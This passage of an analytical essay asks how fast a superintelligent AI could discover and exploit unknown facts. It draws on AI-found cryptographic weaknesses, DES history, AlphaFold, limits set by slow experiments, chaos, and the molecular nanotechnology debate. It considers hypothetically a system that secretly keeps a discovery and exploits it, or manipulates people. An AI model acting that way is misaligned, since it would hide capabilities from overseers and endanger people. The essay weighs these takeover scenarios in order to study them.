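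The public knows about these weaknesses only because the developers reported them. Flipping bits with Rowhammer may crash the computer and attract attention, but someone who works out a secret key from public information can do all the work on their own machines, and the stolen key then looks the same as a legitimate one. If a system or a developer had made such a discovery and kept it secret, outsiders might have had nothing to notice. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which makes it more likely that others will find them too.

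The third premise, that the system could act on its discovery with the means it has, has less support. The attack on the small version of HAWK runs on one server, but the lattice attack needs a quantum computer that may never exist. Whitehouse said the weaknesses in current cryptography would remain a matter for national security agencies, which suggests that exploiting them takes unusual resources. Researchers also set the problems the models worked on, and nobody has reported a model looking for a weakness on its own or concealing what it found.

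Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a machine can test an idea on a small example within seconds and can often check a finished proof automatically. A biologist cannot test a new idea about immune cells in either of these ways.

### A secret method from the 1970s

People have kept a discovery of this kind secret before. In the early 1970s, IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 and banks around the world used. The cipher scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round, it looks up parts of the message in eight tables, called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four.

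IBM had published the tables but not its reasons for choosing them, and the NSA had advised on the design. Many outside experts suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables so that it could read people's messages.

In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented differential cryptanalysis, a new method of attack. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks at how the encrypted versions differ. Every output difference would be equally common if the cipher's tables were perfectly even, but real tables favour some differences. The attacker can follow these small biases through the cipher's rounds to work out the key. The method broke several ciphers that their designers had thought secure, but it worked surprisingly badly against DES. Biham and Shamir eventually needed 2^47 chosen messages, about 140 trillion, to break it.

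Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, explained why in 1994. The team knew about the attack by 1974 and chose the tables to resist it. One rule allowed at most eight of the 32 input pairs with a given difference to produce the same output difference. IBM kept this secret after discussions with the NSA, which was worried about giving away an American advantage.

For about 16 years, a small group knew a usable mathematical fact that the public experts who judged ciphers did not. The experts were in nearly the same position as Yudkowsky's medieval observer with the drawing of an air conditioner. They had the complete tables but could not tell what the tables were for. Some guessed that the tables were meant to weaken the cipher, when the group had in fact used its knowledge to protect it. Outsiders could not have told which was true by inspecting the tables.

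### Conclusions that nobody had drawn

Outside mathematics, a system cannot learn everything by deduction, but people may already have made the measurements it needs. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known example in 1986. He noticed that one group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Another group reported that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers turn white and painful in the cold, tend to have viscous blood and sticky platelets. The two groups rarely cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, which apparently nobody had proposed in print before.

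In 1989 doctors in Albany, New York, published a trial of fish oil for Raynaud's. Among patients with the primary form, which is not caused by another illness, five of the 11 who took fish oil no longer had an attack when the doctors cooled their hands, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. The trial was too small to settle whether fish oil works, but it showed that Swanson's idea was worth testing.

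Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge". There could be a great many of them. The database PubMed lists nearly 40 million papers in biology and medicine, or about 800 trillion possible pairs, and no person can read more than a tiny fraction of the papers. But most pairs are unrelated, and many promising links turn out to be false, so somebody still has to check which of the method's suggestions are true.

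AI systems have begun to do the same thing with harder questions. In 2025 Google tested a system called AI co-scientist on a problem that José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had worked on for about ten years. They study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells. Each virus usually infects only a few kinds of bacteria, so the researchers could not understand why identical pieces of this DNA turned up in very different species. Their experiments eventually showed that the DNA makes its own shell and then attaches tails from many viruses, which let it enter many hosts.

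Before they published this, Penadés gave the AI a short description of the problem and some earlier papers. Two days later it returned five ranked hypotheses, and the first was the one his group had confirmed. The system had a good deal of help, because Penadés had also chosen the question and his group had published evidence in 2023 that these pieces of DNA use the tails of viruses. He agreed that the necessary information was already in print. But other specialists could have read the same papers, and as far as anyone knows, none had worked out the answer.

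The case is good evidence that AI can draw a correct conclusion from published biology before its human readers do. But the AI offered five hypotheses, and only the experiments in London could show that the first was right. A system that planned to rely on such a guess would risk being wrong.

### What AlphaFold learned from

Yudkowsky's story ends with humans secretly working out how the aliens' equivalent of proteins fold, and using that knowledge to build tiny machines in the aliens' world. He later gave an AI the same ability in his nanotechnology scenario. Some critics doubted that any system could predict how proteins fold. A chain of 100 amino acids with only three positions for each has 3^100 possible shapes, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Computer scientists had also proved that no fast method can solve every case of simplified versions of the problem, unless a widely held belief in their field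 is wrong.

In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international contest about as accurately as many laboratory methods could measure them. The organisers had used proteins whose shapes were not yet public, so the system could not have looked up the answers. AlphaFold did not have to solve the problem for every possible chain of amino acids, because evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably, and these have a lot in common.

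AlphaFold learned to predict these shapes from existing data, however, rather than calculating them from the laws of physics. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, which biologists started in 1971 with seven. At the usual estimate of $100,000 per structure, measuring them again would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also compares the protein's amino acid sequence with the sequences of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often accompanies a change in the other, so positions that change together in many species are probably close to each other. Biologists had collected most of those sequences for other reasons.

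AlphaFold partly supports both sides. People had recorded enough information to predict the shapes of most proteins, but for years nobody knew how to extract it. The system also depended on half a century of measurements. According to its developers, its accuracy falls sharply when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives. For such a protein, finding and sequencing more relatives may help more than studying the same data further.

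## How far would slow experiments hold back a superhuman system?

AlphaFold learned from half a century of measurements. For most open questions about cells, materials and brains, nobody has made the measurements yet, so even a superhuman system would have to run experiments or get people to run them. Its intelligence would not make bacteria grow faster. Some critics conclude that such a system would need years or decades to discover much about the physical world, rather than the hours or days that the most alarming scenarios assume.

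### The objection to "thinkism"

The American writer Kevin Kelly made this objection in 2008. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he imagines that a machine smarter than any human appears in 2045, and says that "not much" happens the next day. Thinkism is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody could find out how cells age by reading the whole scientific literature and thinking about it. Scientists would need many new experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years of what he calls calendar time. Simulating a cell would not avoid the delay, because somebody would have to check the simulation against real cells, which live at their own pace.

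Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science and expects it to ask questions no human would ask. But he goes too far when he says that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. Theorists largely closed the muon gap by improving their calculations, and Janot and Jadach corrected the count of neutrino types using data from a collider that had shut down 19 years earlier.

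Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, put more weight on institutions. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, and predicts that it will transform the economy over decades. They argue that new methods, products built on them and widespread use each arrive at a different speed. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they added that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not overcome them by improving its own design. They have kept to this view. In an August 2026 essay, they argue from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

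Much of Kapoor and Narayanan's case concerns how long companies take to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and reorganise their work. A system that used an unknown fact to do harm could skip all of that. They acknowledged in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hostile system would still face Kelly's problem, the time that experiments take.

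### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), rejects both instant transformation and the view that greater intelligence would add little. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to be a biologist, asks how much faster a given task would go if the people doing it were smarter. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and in the same way research can run short of things other than intelligence. He lists five:

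- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and hardware take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- The data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
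- Physical laws forbid some things altogether.

Amodei assumes an AI that respects the limits people set, and he says an AI that ignored them belongs in a discussion of risks. So those limits, the fourth item, would restrain a hostile system much less than the other items would.

Amodei guesses that AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He thinks more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time. He doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year, because too many animal experiments and new instruments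 would have to work the first time.

He also argues that many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This example is less clear than it looks, because the research depended on experiments. In 2007, experiments first showed that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses, and in 2012 they showed how to aim its cutting enzyme. A superhuman biologist might have guessed both results much earlier, but would still have had to test them.

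### Thinking faster and experimenting less

The disagreement between Kelly and Amodei is largely about whether intelligence can reduce the number of experiments. Suppose that thinking takes up a share t of a project's time and experiments take up the rest, 1 − t. If the thinking goes a times faster and the project needs only 1/b as many experiments, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / [t/a + (1 − t)/b]

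Suppose a ten-year project consists of five years of thinking and five of experiments, done one after another. Instant thinking cuts it to five years, which is only twice as fast. If the system also needs only a tenth as many experiments, the project takes six months, which is twenty times as fast. If thinking was only a tenth of the work, instant thinking alone barely helps, but also cutting the experiments tenfold makes the project about eleven times as fast.

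The first Covid vaccines fit Kelly's picture. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the United States authorised the vaccine that December. Faster thinking could have saved at most two days. But a better idea can shorten the trial that tests it, because a trial's length depends partly on how well the product works. Amodei points out that most clinical trials are large and slow because the drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many.

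In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones builds a fuller version of this calculation. He treats research as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. He assumes that the tasks done worst hold back the rest, and cites an earlier study of hundreds of fields that supports this. In his central case, machines account for a third of research spending, and making them infinitely good at what they already do speeds up progress by a factor of only 2.25. Removing the delay from a third of the work gives a factor of 1.5, and moving the money saved to the remaining tasks multiplies that by another 1.5. If AI can improve only half of the machines' tasks, because a centrifuge or a telescope doesn't benefit from intelligence, the factor drops to 1.44.

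The results change greatly if AI also takes over tasks from people. Progress becomes at most four times faster if infinitely capable machines do a quarter of the tasks people now do, and at most 225 times faster if they do nine-tenths. Jones therefore expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

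His best evidence is that computers have already made some research tasks vastly faster without a matching gain in knowledge. His computer finishes in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists do not understand the economy thousands of times better than they used to. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, is similarly sceptical of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has described AlphaFold's output as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". Few patients have noticed a difference, since predicting a protein's shape is only one early step in making a drug.

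However, Jones's model assumes a fixed list of tasks. Machines can do more of the tasks and do each one better, but the model leaves out the possibility of an insight that makes most of them unnecessary. Such an insight produced most of the speed-up in the ten-year project.

### How few experiments could be enough?

A yes-or-no trial yields at most one bit of information, which sets a minimum number of trials. Suppose that one of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) hypotheses is true and that all are equally likely. Checking them one at a time takes about 524,000 trials on average, or roughly 10,000 years at a week per trial. An ideal experimenter designs each trial so that half of the remaining hypotheses predict one result and half predict the other. Each result then eliminates half of them, so the experimenter finds the answer in 20 trials, which take 20 weeks. No intelligence could reliably do it in fewer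 yes-or-no trials.

Real experiments are also noisy. If a trial gives the wrong answer one time in ten, it supplies only about half a bit of information, and the experimenter needs about 38 trials on average.

A system with several laboratories could finish sooner by running trials at the same time, though it would need just as many trials. It could number the hypotheses in 20-digit binary and use each trial to find one digit of the true hypothesis's number. No trial depends on another's result, so 20 laboratories could finish in a week. Biologists can rarely run all their trials at once like this, because they usually need one result to know what to ask next.

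Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that standard economic models overlook this problem. He gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the project, they will not succeed in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools can raise the limit. With an accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, the engineers could test many changes at once. Trammell adds that copies of one AI model tend to share biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

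The calculation with 20 trials also assumes that the list includes the true hypothesis. In 1985 few physicists would have listed copper oxide ceramics among the materials likely to superconduct at 90 kelvin. Twenty perfect trials on a million of the usual metals and alloys would have led them to the best candidate on the list, which would still have been wrong. A system can reduce this risk by including stranger hypotheses, and doubling the list adds only one trial under ideal conditions. It is harder to think of the right hypothesis at all, and to design an experiment that could distinguish half of the list from the other half.

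### What automated laboratories have achieved

In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California described the A-Lab, the best-known attempt to automate the whole experimental cycle. Robots mix powders, heat them and take X-ray measurements of the result, while software interprets the measurements and chooses the next recipe. The lab ran about 350 experiments in 17 days. Its makers said it produced 41 new materials out of the 58 they tried to make, but that claim is disputed.

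Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined the data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In the predicted compounds, each metal had its own place in the crystal. About two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds in which the metals were scattered at random among those places. The robots had worked quickly, but the software misidentified these compounds because the two kinds of crystal can produce very similar X-ray patterns.

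The same mistake seems to have happened again in January 2025, when Microsoft researchers reported that MatterGen, an AI model that proposes materials with chosen properties, had designed a new compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, which a laboratory in Shenzhen had made. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out that it looked like a disordered compound that chemists had described in 1972, and that the 1972 compound was in the model's training data. Estimates of the time AI saves have also needed correcting. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a widely quoted paper from 2024, reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44 per cent more materials with AI's help. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the paper's author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data.

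Later automated projects have had more success, mostly at improving things that people already knew how to make. In 2025 another MIT group described CRESt, a system that tested more than 900 mixtures of elements as fuel-cell catalysts, running 3,500 electrical tests in three months. Its best catalyst, a mixture of eight elements, delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. People still did most of the work of finding out why experiments went wrong.

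In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots to run, with the aim of making a protein more cheaply outside living cells. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures in only six rounds, because they could test thousands at once, and the cost fell by 40 per cent. The work concerned one standard protein, and success was easy to measure.

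Researchers can also save time by measuring differently. In an automated laboratory at North Carolina State University, chemicals react while flowing through a thin tube. The system used to wait for each reaction to settle, which took up to an hour. In 2025 the researchers had it vary the mixture continuously and take a reading every half second, which produced at least ten times as much data. The chemicals reacted no faster, but the system no longer had to wait for them to settle before measuring. Kelly's argument underestimates such savings because he assumes that nature alone determines how long an experiment takes, when it depends partly on the method.

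### Fewer trials in biology

AI has also started to reduce the number of trials that biologists need. In June 2025 Chai Discovery used an AI model to design antibodies, proteins that stick to a chosen target. It tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one that worked for half of the targets, in a single round that took about two weeks. About 16 per cent of the designs stuck to their targets, compared with a usual rate of 0.1 per cent or less for earlier computer methods. This cuts the number of trials by more than the tenfold reduction in the worked example, but only for one step in making a medicine.

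In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that an AI model had written complete genomes for a small virus that infects bacteria. They tested about 300, and 16 produced working viruses. Nobody could have obtained that many from 300 random sequences. But the model had learned from a great many natural genomes, and the researchers had started from one of the simplest and best-studied viruses.

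AI systems have also chosen promising drugs to test. Gary Peltz, a physician at Stanford, asked Google's AI co-scientist for drugs that might treat liver scarring. Two of the three types it proposed reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue, while neither of the two that Peltz picked himself did. The research organisation FutureHouse used an AI system called Robin to look for a treatment for a common cause of blindness in old age. Robin proposed hypotheses and analysed the results, and people did the laboratory work. In about two and a half months, Robin identified a glaucoma drug that had a promising effect on eye cells. These laboratory results don't show that any of these drugs would help patients.

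The drug rentosertib shows how long that next step takes. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both a target for treating a fatal lung disease and the molecule to act on it. The company reached a candidate drug in about 18 months, rather than the more typical three to four years. It then had to test the drug's safety in healthy volunteers and try it in patients. In 2025 it published the results of a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, those on the highest dose could breathe out slightly more air than at the start, and those on the placebo slightly less. Six years after the project began, doctors still needed larger and longer trials to find out whether the drug works.

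These cases fit the contrast Duraisamy (2025) draws in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* between mathematics, where "the feedback loop is tight", and drugs and materials. He writes that an AI may design a drug in hours, but testing it in mice and then humans will take years, and robotic laboratories will shorten only some of that.

### Simulation in place of experiment

A system with an accurate simulator could run its experiments at the speed of its computers. This is already possible for some materials. In 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released the results of more than 100 million calculations on molecules, which took six billion hours of processor time. The calculations used density functional theory, the usual method for estimating how a molecule's atoms will move. AI models trained on the results can make these estimates about 10,000 times faster, but they reproduce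 the theory's errors and will probably fail where it fails badly, as it does for the copper oxides.

Cells are much harder to simulate. Several groups have trained large AI models on data from millions of cells, partly to predict what happens when someone switches a gene on or off. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven such models in 2025. For pairs of genes, they compared the models with a simple rule that adds the two genes' separate effects and assumes that neither gene alters the other's effect. No model did better than the rule. Genes often do alter each other's effects, as the experiments on 23 million strains of yeast showed, and experimenters would most want a simulator to predict these interactions.

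Kelly's point about checking simulations therefore holds for living things. It applies much less to the radio chips and gravitational-wave detectors that computers have designed, because physicists long ago tested the equations used to simulate them.

### Chaos

More experiments would not help with some questions. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) collects reasons to think that chaos limits any intelligence. In a chaotic system, a small error δ in what the observer knows grows in time t to about δe^(t/τ), where τ is called the Lyapunov time. If a forecast is useful until the error reaches a size Δ, it lasts for

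t = τ ln(Δ/δ)

The length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so measuring a thousand times more precisely adds just 6.9τ. AI Impacts, a research group, puts the Lyapunov time τ for chaotic activity in networks of neurons at less than a second. Measuring a brain a thousand times more precisely would therefore extend a detailed forecast of that activity by less than seven seconds. Even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would soon behave differently from the original.

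AI Impacts uses this to criticise stories in which an AI says something that slightly alters a person's tone of voice and so sets off a long chain of events ending in catastrophe. No system could plan such a chain, because at some point the outcome would depend on something chaotic. The group also thinks people may be harder to manipulate than some writers fear, since a system could not simulate a particular person and test thousands of messages on the copy.

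A 2025 study suggests that poor knowledge of the starting conditions accounts for much of the present limit on weather forecasting, which AI Impacts puts at ten days. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington adjusted the starting conditions in an AI weather model, and its forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. However, they made the adjustments using records of the weather that followed, which a real forecaster would not have.

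Chaos also limits prediction more than it limits control. AI Impacts gives the example of pinball, in which nobody can predict the ball's path after a few bounces, but a better player reacts faster or steers the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. A system could likewise choose plans that don't depend on chaotic details, and correct its course as events unfolded. It could often rely on averages as well. In the British experiments, AI models changed people's opinions by supplying many factual claims, without anything like a simulation of the listener's brain.

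The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a stronger version of the sceptical argument. They argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones, and cite Swedish data in which doctors and lawyers scored higher on cognitive tests than mayors and chief executives. If they are right, people using specialised AI tools might compete with a superintelligence at running a company or a country. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and because intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic conditions.

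Reason's review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares adds that markets and societies react to whatever anyone does to them, so a system that experimented on them would have to contend with many other actors. This is a good reason to doubt that it could steer a whole civilisation as planned, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could exploit one flaw in one machine.

### Where nature sets the pace

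The length of a single trial varies enormously between fields. In the table below, the figures for animals and colliders are typical or historical, and the rest come from experiments already described.

| Trial | Time for one trial | Trials in a year, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| One of TREVEX's tests for flaws in a processor | Less than a thousandth of a second | About 50 billion |
| Looking for flipped bits in a memory chip between refreshes | 64 thousandths of a second | About 500 million |
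| Thompson's test of one circuit | 5 seconds | About 6 million |
| Chai's round of antibody tests | 2 weeks | 26 |
| Test of a drug against ageing in mice | 2 to 3 years | Fewer than one |
| Large Hadron Collider, from approval to first collisions | 15 years | Fewer than one |

Intelligence can help only in limited ways with the entries at the bottom. A system could run many mouse experiments at once, or look for a chemical in the blood that shows within weeks how fast an animal is ageing. But confirming that the chemical predicts lifespan would take at least one lifetime of the animal. Better designs and more robots could speed up building a collider, as Amodei suggests, though its builders would still have to dig the tunnel and make thousands of magnets.

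The sceptics' argument hardly applies at the top of the table, because a program can run millions of trials on its own processor. Software is even faster to test. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. One program it produced assigns work to the computers in Google's data centres and saves, on average, 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

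Kelly's examples, a cure for ageing and fusion power, are things people want for their own sake, so scientists have to pursue them however slow the work is. A system looking for any usable advantage could choose its questions by how quickly it could test the answers. Its inability to cure ageing in a week would therefore be weak evidence of what else it might find in that time.

The sceptics are right that slow experiments would hold back a system looking for unknown laws of physics. If any remain that would matter, the system would probably need new accelerators or detectors to find them, and those take years to build. The sceptics are also largely right about unknown facts about living things. A system might need far fewer experiments than people do, but it would usually still have to wait weeks or months for each round, and years for questions about the whole human body. New materials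 fall in between, since a robot can make and test some of them in hours. The sceptics are wrong about mathematics, cryptography, software, and hardware quirks that a system can measure for itself.

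## What does the dispute over molecular nanotechnology show?

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way to build products using machines that place atoms or molecules one at a time. Nobody has built such a machine. Engineers, chemists and physicists agree about the laws of physics involved, but they have argued since the 1980s about whether anyone could build one. The dispute matters to the argument about AI because Yudkowsky often uses this technology to illustrate what a superintelligence could do. It also shows how well experts can judge a large consequence of known laws before anyone has tested it.

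### Drexler's proposal

In 1959 the American physicist Richard Feynman suggested in a talk that nothing in physics prevents people from arranging atoms one by one. In *Molecular engineering* (1981), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a way to do it, starting with proteins. Cells already contain protein motors and pumps, and they build every protein with the ribosome, a molecular machine that joins amino acids in the order a gene specifies. Drexler argued that people who could design proteins could build machines that hold reactive molecules in chosen positions, and then use those machines to make better ones from tougher materials.

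Nobody at the time could predict how a natural protein folds. Drexler replied that an engineer has an easier job than a biologist, because the engineer can choose a protein whose shape is easy to predict, while the biologist has to work with the proteins that evolution produced. He was right. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein with a fold that biologists had never seen in nature, 17 years before AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most natural ones.

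Drexler called the eventual machine an assembler in *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book for the general public. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares it to an industrial robot that controls when and where each chemical reaction happens. Chemists normally mix molecules and let them collide at random, so a molecule with two similar reactive sites may react at either one. An assembler would bring a reactive fragment to one site and keep it away from the others, a method called mechanosynthesis. Unlike in metal machining, small positioning errors would not build up from step to step. *Making sense of the molecular machine shop*, in Semiconductor Digest, explains that a chemical bond either forms or doesn't, so a fragment that bonds at the right site ends up exactly where the design requires.

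Drexler estimated that an assembler and its equipment might contain a billion atoms. If the assembler placed a million atoms a second, it could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. In ten hours, the number of assemblers could double 36 times, from one to about 69 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on an estimated speed and assumes that every copy has all the materials and energy it needs.

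Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter of a 1991 book that Drexler co-wrote, says that scientific knowledge already forty years old was enough to analyse molecular nanotechnology, though not to build it. Drexler was therefore claiming to have found a previously unknown consequence of known laws.

### How much would heat shake the machine?

Drexler made his technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992). One of its main calculations concerns heat, which keeps all atoms in motion and could make a tool miss its target. Drexler treated the machine as a spring. The typical distance σ by which heat displaces the tip of the tool is

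σ = √(k_B T/k_s)

where T is the absolute temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and k_s is the stiffness of the machine. At room temperature k_B T is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Drexler designed an arm about 100 nanometres long, made of about four million atoms, with a stiffness of about 25 newtons per metre. The tool and the object being built would also bend a little. If this reduces the overall stiffness to 10 newtons per metre, the tip wanders by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

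The tip would need to gain an energy of ½k_s d² from heat to reach a wrong site a distance d away. For a site 0.15 nanometres away, this energy is 27 times k_B T. The chance of a displacement falls as e^(−E/k_B T), where E is the energy needed, so the tip would be at the wrong site about once in 600 billion tries. Drexler thought well-designed systems could make fewer than one error in 10¹⁵ operations.

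The estimate is very sensitive to stiffness. If k_s is 1 instead of 10, the energy needed is only 2.7 times k_B T, and the chance of an error rises to about one in 15. This is why Drexler wanted to build with diamond and similar materials, which he called diamondoid. The calculation also makes three assumptions that critics attacked: that the machine works in a vacuum, that its parts keep their designed shapes, and that the fragment reacts as intended once it reaches the right place.

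### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a molecule of 60 carbon atoms. Both men had interests at stake. Drexler had co-founded the Foresight Institute to promote and prepare for nanotechnology, and Smalley was a leading spokesman for the US government's nanotechnology programme. According to the Foresight Institute, Smalley wanted to dismiss public fears of runaway machines because they threatened the programme's funding.

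In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley argued that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". He had two reasons:

- **Fat fingers.** A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, in a region about a nanometre across. A machine would need a finger to control each of them, but the fingers would also consist of atoms, so there would not be room for them all.
- **Sticky fingers.** An atom that bonds to the finger holding it may not let go at the right moment.

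Smalley also calculated that a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material. Drexler did not dispute this, since he had always said that assemblers would have to work in enormous numbers.

Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that his assemblers would have no such fingers. They would hold a reactive molecule by one end and bring the other end to its target, as enzymes and ribosomes do. In July he complained in a second letter, *Toward closure*, that he was still waiting for an answer, and said that Smalley had apparently withdrawn the claim of impossibility.

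Smalley answered that December in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), an exchange published in *Chemical & Engineering News* with an introduction by its reporter Rudy Baum. He agreed that fingers would not work and that something like an enzyme might. But enzymes need water, he said, so a machine that relied on them could make only the kinds of things living cells make, not crystals of silicon or steel. If Drexler wanted to work without water, he would have to say what chemistry he had in mind. Pushing two molecules together would not be enough, because the outcome of a reaction depends on the motion of many surrounding atoms.

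Drexler answered that his machines would move molecules mechanically in a vacuum, without enzymes or water. They would avoid most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley was not persuaded, and accused Drexler of living in a pretend world where atoms go wherever a computer program directs them, and of frightening children.

Smalley's objection about fingers applied to a machine that Drexler had not proposed. *grey goo is unlikely*, a post itself sceptical of nanomachines, records the complaint that Smalley made up an unworkable approach and argued against it. His claim about water was also too strong, because chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water. In a letter the next year, which Foresight Institute reprinted in part, Drexler said that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion, but of none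 willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water.

Smalley's point about the surrounding atoms was better, but he gave no calculation showing that it ruled out positional control. In 1999, two years before his article, Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho at Cornell University used the tip of a microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to a chosen iron atom at 13 kelvin.

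Drexler left large gaps too. He could not point to a working tool for building in diamond, his calculations covered only a few of the reactions an assembler would need, and he had no detailed plan for making the first one. The New Atlantis (2004) wrote that nobody had been able to "sustain a scientific case" against him since *Nanosystems*. That was a fair description of the debate but weak evidence that assemblers are possible, since few scientists had tried to refute him in detail and no assembler existed to test.

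### Thermal motion, surfaces and an official verdict

Richard Jones, a British physicist then at the University of Sheffield, made more careful objections in his 2004 book *Soft Machines* and in later articles. He accepts that nanomachines are possible, because cells are full of them, but thinks that Drexler copied the wrong kind of machine. In water, molecules constantly bombard a nanometre-sized part from all sides, and surfaces that touch tend to stick. Cells depend on both effects. Random motion brings the parts of a protein complex together, and sticky patches hold them in place. Cells also use flexible parts, such as the motor proteins in muscle, which work by bending. A machine made of rigid gears would have to resist both the bombardment and the sticking.

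Richard Jones also doubted that small diamond parts would keep their shape. Surface atoms have fewer neighbours than those inside, so they often rearrange, and the outer layers of a tiny diamond can turn into something more like graphite. In a part a few nanometres wide, a large share of the atoms are at the surface. He also asked how a machine that needs a perfect vacuum could take in raw materials from its surroundings without letting in anything else.

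*Nanosystems* proposed solutions to some of these problems. Hydrogen atoms attached to a diamond surface stop many rearrangements, stiff parts resist thermal motion, and a series of binding sites could filter the incoming molecules. But these solutions existed only on paper, and physicists could not say how well they would work together. Richard Jones presented his doubts as a list of research problems and did not claim to have proved the machines impossible.

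The US Congress asked for an official opinion on the technology, and a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, investigated. *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (Phoenix, 2005), a paper presented to the committee at its request, set out several possible routes to the technology. In its 2006 report, the committee agreed that people could make theoretical calculations about such systems. But it concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions the systems could carry out, how fast they would work, how many errors they would make or how efficiently they would use energy. It also could not say which line of research was most likely to succeed, and recommended funding researchers who could link their models to experiments.

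Fourteen years after *Nanosystems*, the committee neither accepted Drexler's numbers nor found a mistake that invalidated them. Nobody had tested the approximations behind those numbers on anything like an assembler.

### Moving atoms one at a time

Experimenters had meanwhile learned to move single atoms. They mostly use the scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface and measures the small current that flows between them. In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM used one to drag 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface and spell the company's name. The work took about 22 hours at 4 kelvin. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so moving the atoms involved little chemistry.

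Later groups moved atoms with much stronger bonds. In 2003, researchers at Osaka University pulled single silicon atoms out of a silicon surface at 78 kelvin by pressing a tip against them, then put atoms back, all without using voltage. In 2008, a related group exchanged atoms between a tip and a surface at room temperature, and wrote the letters "Si" with 12 silicon atoms in about an hour and a half. This shows that positional control is possible at room temperature despite thermal motion, at least for simple exchanges on a flat surface.

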